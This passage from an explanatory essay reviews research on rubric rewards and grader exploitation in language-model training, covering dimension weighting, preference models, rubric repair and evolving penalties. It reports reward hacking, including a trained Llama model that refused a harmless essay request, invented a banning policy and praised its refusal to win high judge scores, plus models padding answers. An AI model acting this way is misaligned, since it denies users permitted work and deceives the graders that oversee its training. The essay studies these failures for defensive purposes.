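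Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes random removal less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement, removing each with a probability of 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together raised outside scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But removing too much is harmful. In medicine, a removal rate of 60% gave a late score slightly below the full rubric's.

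### Weighting the dimensions equally

A rubric can cover a duty and still give it too little weight, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with accuracy. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) looked for this problem within the total score by sorting the criteria in a set of chat rubrics into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As training raised the total score, the score for communication style stagnated. Scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily, while the model earned more credit by listing irrelevant or repetitive material.

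The proposed remedy compares a group of answers to the same question separately on each dimension. It converts each dimension's scores to standard deviations above or below the group average, then averages the dimensions with equal weights. Content and style would therefore count equally even if the rubric gave content 90% of the weight and style 10%.

| Answer | Content | Style | Weighted total | Equal-weight score |
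|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | −0.78 |

The ordinary total favours A despite its poor style, while equal weighting clearly favours B.

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps and averaged its scores over the last third of training. In Arena-Hard, a language model compares each answer to a demanding user request with a fixed competitor's answer. ResearchQA contains scholarly questions, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

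| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Plain rubric | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Equal weighting | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The gain on GPQA Diamond is useful evidence because the test is multiple choice, so a model cannot raise its score through flattery. Equal weighting helped least in medicine, where the dimensions were already more balanced. The total rubric score rose about as fast under equal weighting as under the plain rubric, so the improvement did not come from slower training.

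The result depends on how the dimensions are balanced. Averaging them without first standardising their scores gave 64.8 on Arena-Hard, worse than the plain rubric, probably because dimensions whose scores varied widely dominated the average.

Conciseness, the neglected duty, also scored higher than under ordinary training. At step 600, answers averaged 4,496 in length, compared with 5,180 under the plain rubric. But they had averaged 3,279 at step 400, so equal weighting slowed the growth without stopping it. These rubrics measured conciseness but underweighted it, and rebalancing cannot add weight to a duty that has no criteria.

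### Adding an overall judgement

Xia and colleagues added the score of a preference model, which predicts which answer people would like better overall, to cover dimensions missing from the rubric. Because this score partly overlaps with the rubric, they estimated how much of it the rubric's dimensions could predict, subtracted that part, and treated the remainder as an extra dimension. For example, if the rubric's dimensions predict a preference score of 0.8 for an answer that receives 1.1, only the remaining 0.3 is rescaled and counted.

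Training on the preference score alone gave an Arena-Hard result of 77.1 late in training, well above any version of the rubric alone. Adding the score to the rubric as an ordinary extra dimension gave 78.1, and subtracting its overlap with the rubric first gave 79.6. Most of the gain came from the overall judgement. Similarly, the manager's evaluation in Pakistan outperformed test-based pay on pupils' enjoyment of school. However, Arena-Hard also asks a language model for an overall preference, so the reward closely resembled the benchmark. Xia and colleagues did not identify which missing duties the rest of the preference score represented, or score those duties separately.

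Liu and colleagues found that models can learn to exploit a reward based on overall judgement. They trained judges to score the quality of answers from 0 to 9 by imitating a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the judges' scores to train other models. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models learned to get high scores from them, but gpt-oss-120b's ratings of those models' answers eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b made its scores agree more closely with that model's on a fixed set of answers, but did not prevent the exploitation.

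Training with judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to work much better, because gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the answers kept rising too. But when asked for an essay on habits for success, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the model's answers, and all of them used this strategy. gpt-oss-120b still rated such answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to expose the trick.

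The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which gave the model 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's far more capable o3. The model was neglecting all its duties, measured and unmeasured, while two outside judges scored its work highly. An outside score is therefore weak evidence about unmeasured duties unless someone also reads the answers or checks them in a way that persuasion cannot influence.

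### Repairing the grader

Another approach is to find and fill gaps in what the grader checks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training starts. One language model writes an answer that earns full marks but has a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that did so but placed Paris in Asia passed.

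Repairing rubrics is a direct attempt to turn unmeasured duties into measured ones. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals, although on one set of questions the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. Yang and colleagues then trained three models against the rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The advantage over unrepaired rubrics was large for the smallest model, which won 24.3% of length-adjusted comparisons instead of 18.2%, but tiny for the strongest, which won 42.4% instead of 41.7%. These measures again depend on a language model's overall preference, so they don't show whether the models improved on the duties that the repairs added.

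A developer can also revise the grader during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read samples of the trained model's output and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the preference score alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training remained useful for longer and the final results were better. This method can catch padding that nobody foresaw, but a model looking for bad habits may overlook missing work.

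In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) removed the content that a criterion required from medical answers and found that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, still credited the criterion 82% of the time. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 70% of the time. Their method gives credit only if the judge finds the required content in the answer and evidence to support it. Between training stages, it also clarifies ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to types of criteria that the model often fails.

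On the accuracy part of the hardest HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 8.8 to 10.6 with a fixed rubric and to 13.0 with the full method, which updates the rubric during training. Retraining from the start with the final rubric gave only 9.0, so the final wording alone does not explain the gain. Fan and Yoon suggest that the gain came from matching the rubric to the model's errors at each stage. But a different training algorithm without rubric updates reached 13.3, and each setting was run only once. The revisions must also preserve the original requirements, so the method can only enforce duties already in the rubric.

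### Strengthening the agent's commitment

The remedies so far change the grader or the agent's response to it. A developer could instead train the agent to have a higher baseline willingness, which employers can raise only indirectly, by hiring or persuasion.

The earlier example with two duties shows why this is attractive. With a willingness of 0.1 for each duty and a reward of 0.9 for the measured one, the agent produced work worth 2.19, and removing the reward helped only if the agent had to use its whole budget. If the reward stays and the willingness for each duty rises to 1, the unmeasured duty receives 22% of the effort instead of 1%. The work's value rises to 2.70 with a fixed budget and to 3.49 when the agent chooses its total effort. Commitment improves the work in both cases because it adds effort to the neglected duty without removing the reason to do the measured one.

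Whether training can produce such commitment is a separate question. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several methods on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. By contrast, training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

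That last result resembles teaching to the test, and it suggests that a developer should not try to instil diligence just by rewarding the duties an evaluation will examine. Training on the reasons for good conduct carried over better. But misbehaviour in a dilemma differs from leaving out documentation in a long, ordinary job, where the agent faces no obvious moral choice and may not notice the omission.

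Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Later training against a narrow grader could also weaken whatever commitment a model has acquired, as the growing influence of graders on o3 suggests. A developer who relies on commitment would therefore need to check the agent's unmeasured work after all other training, on jobs like those the agent will actually do.
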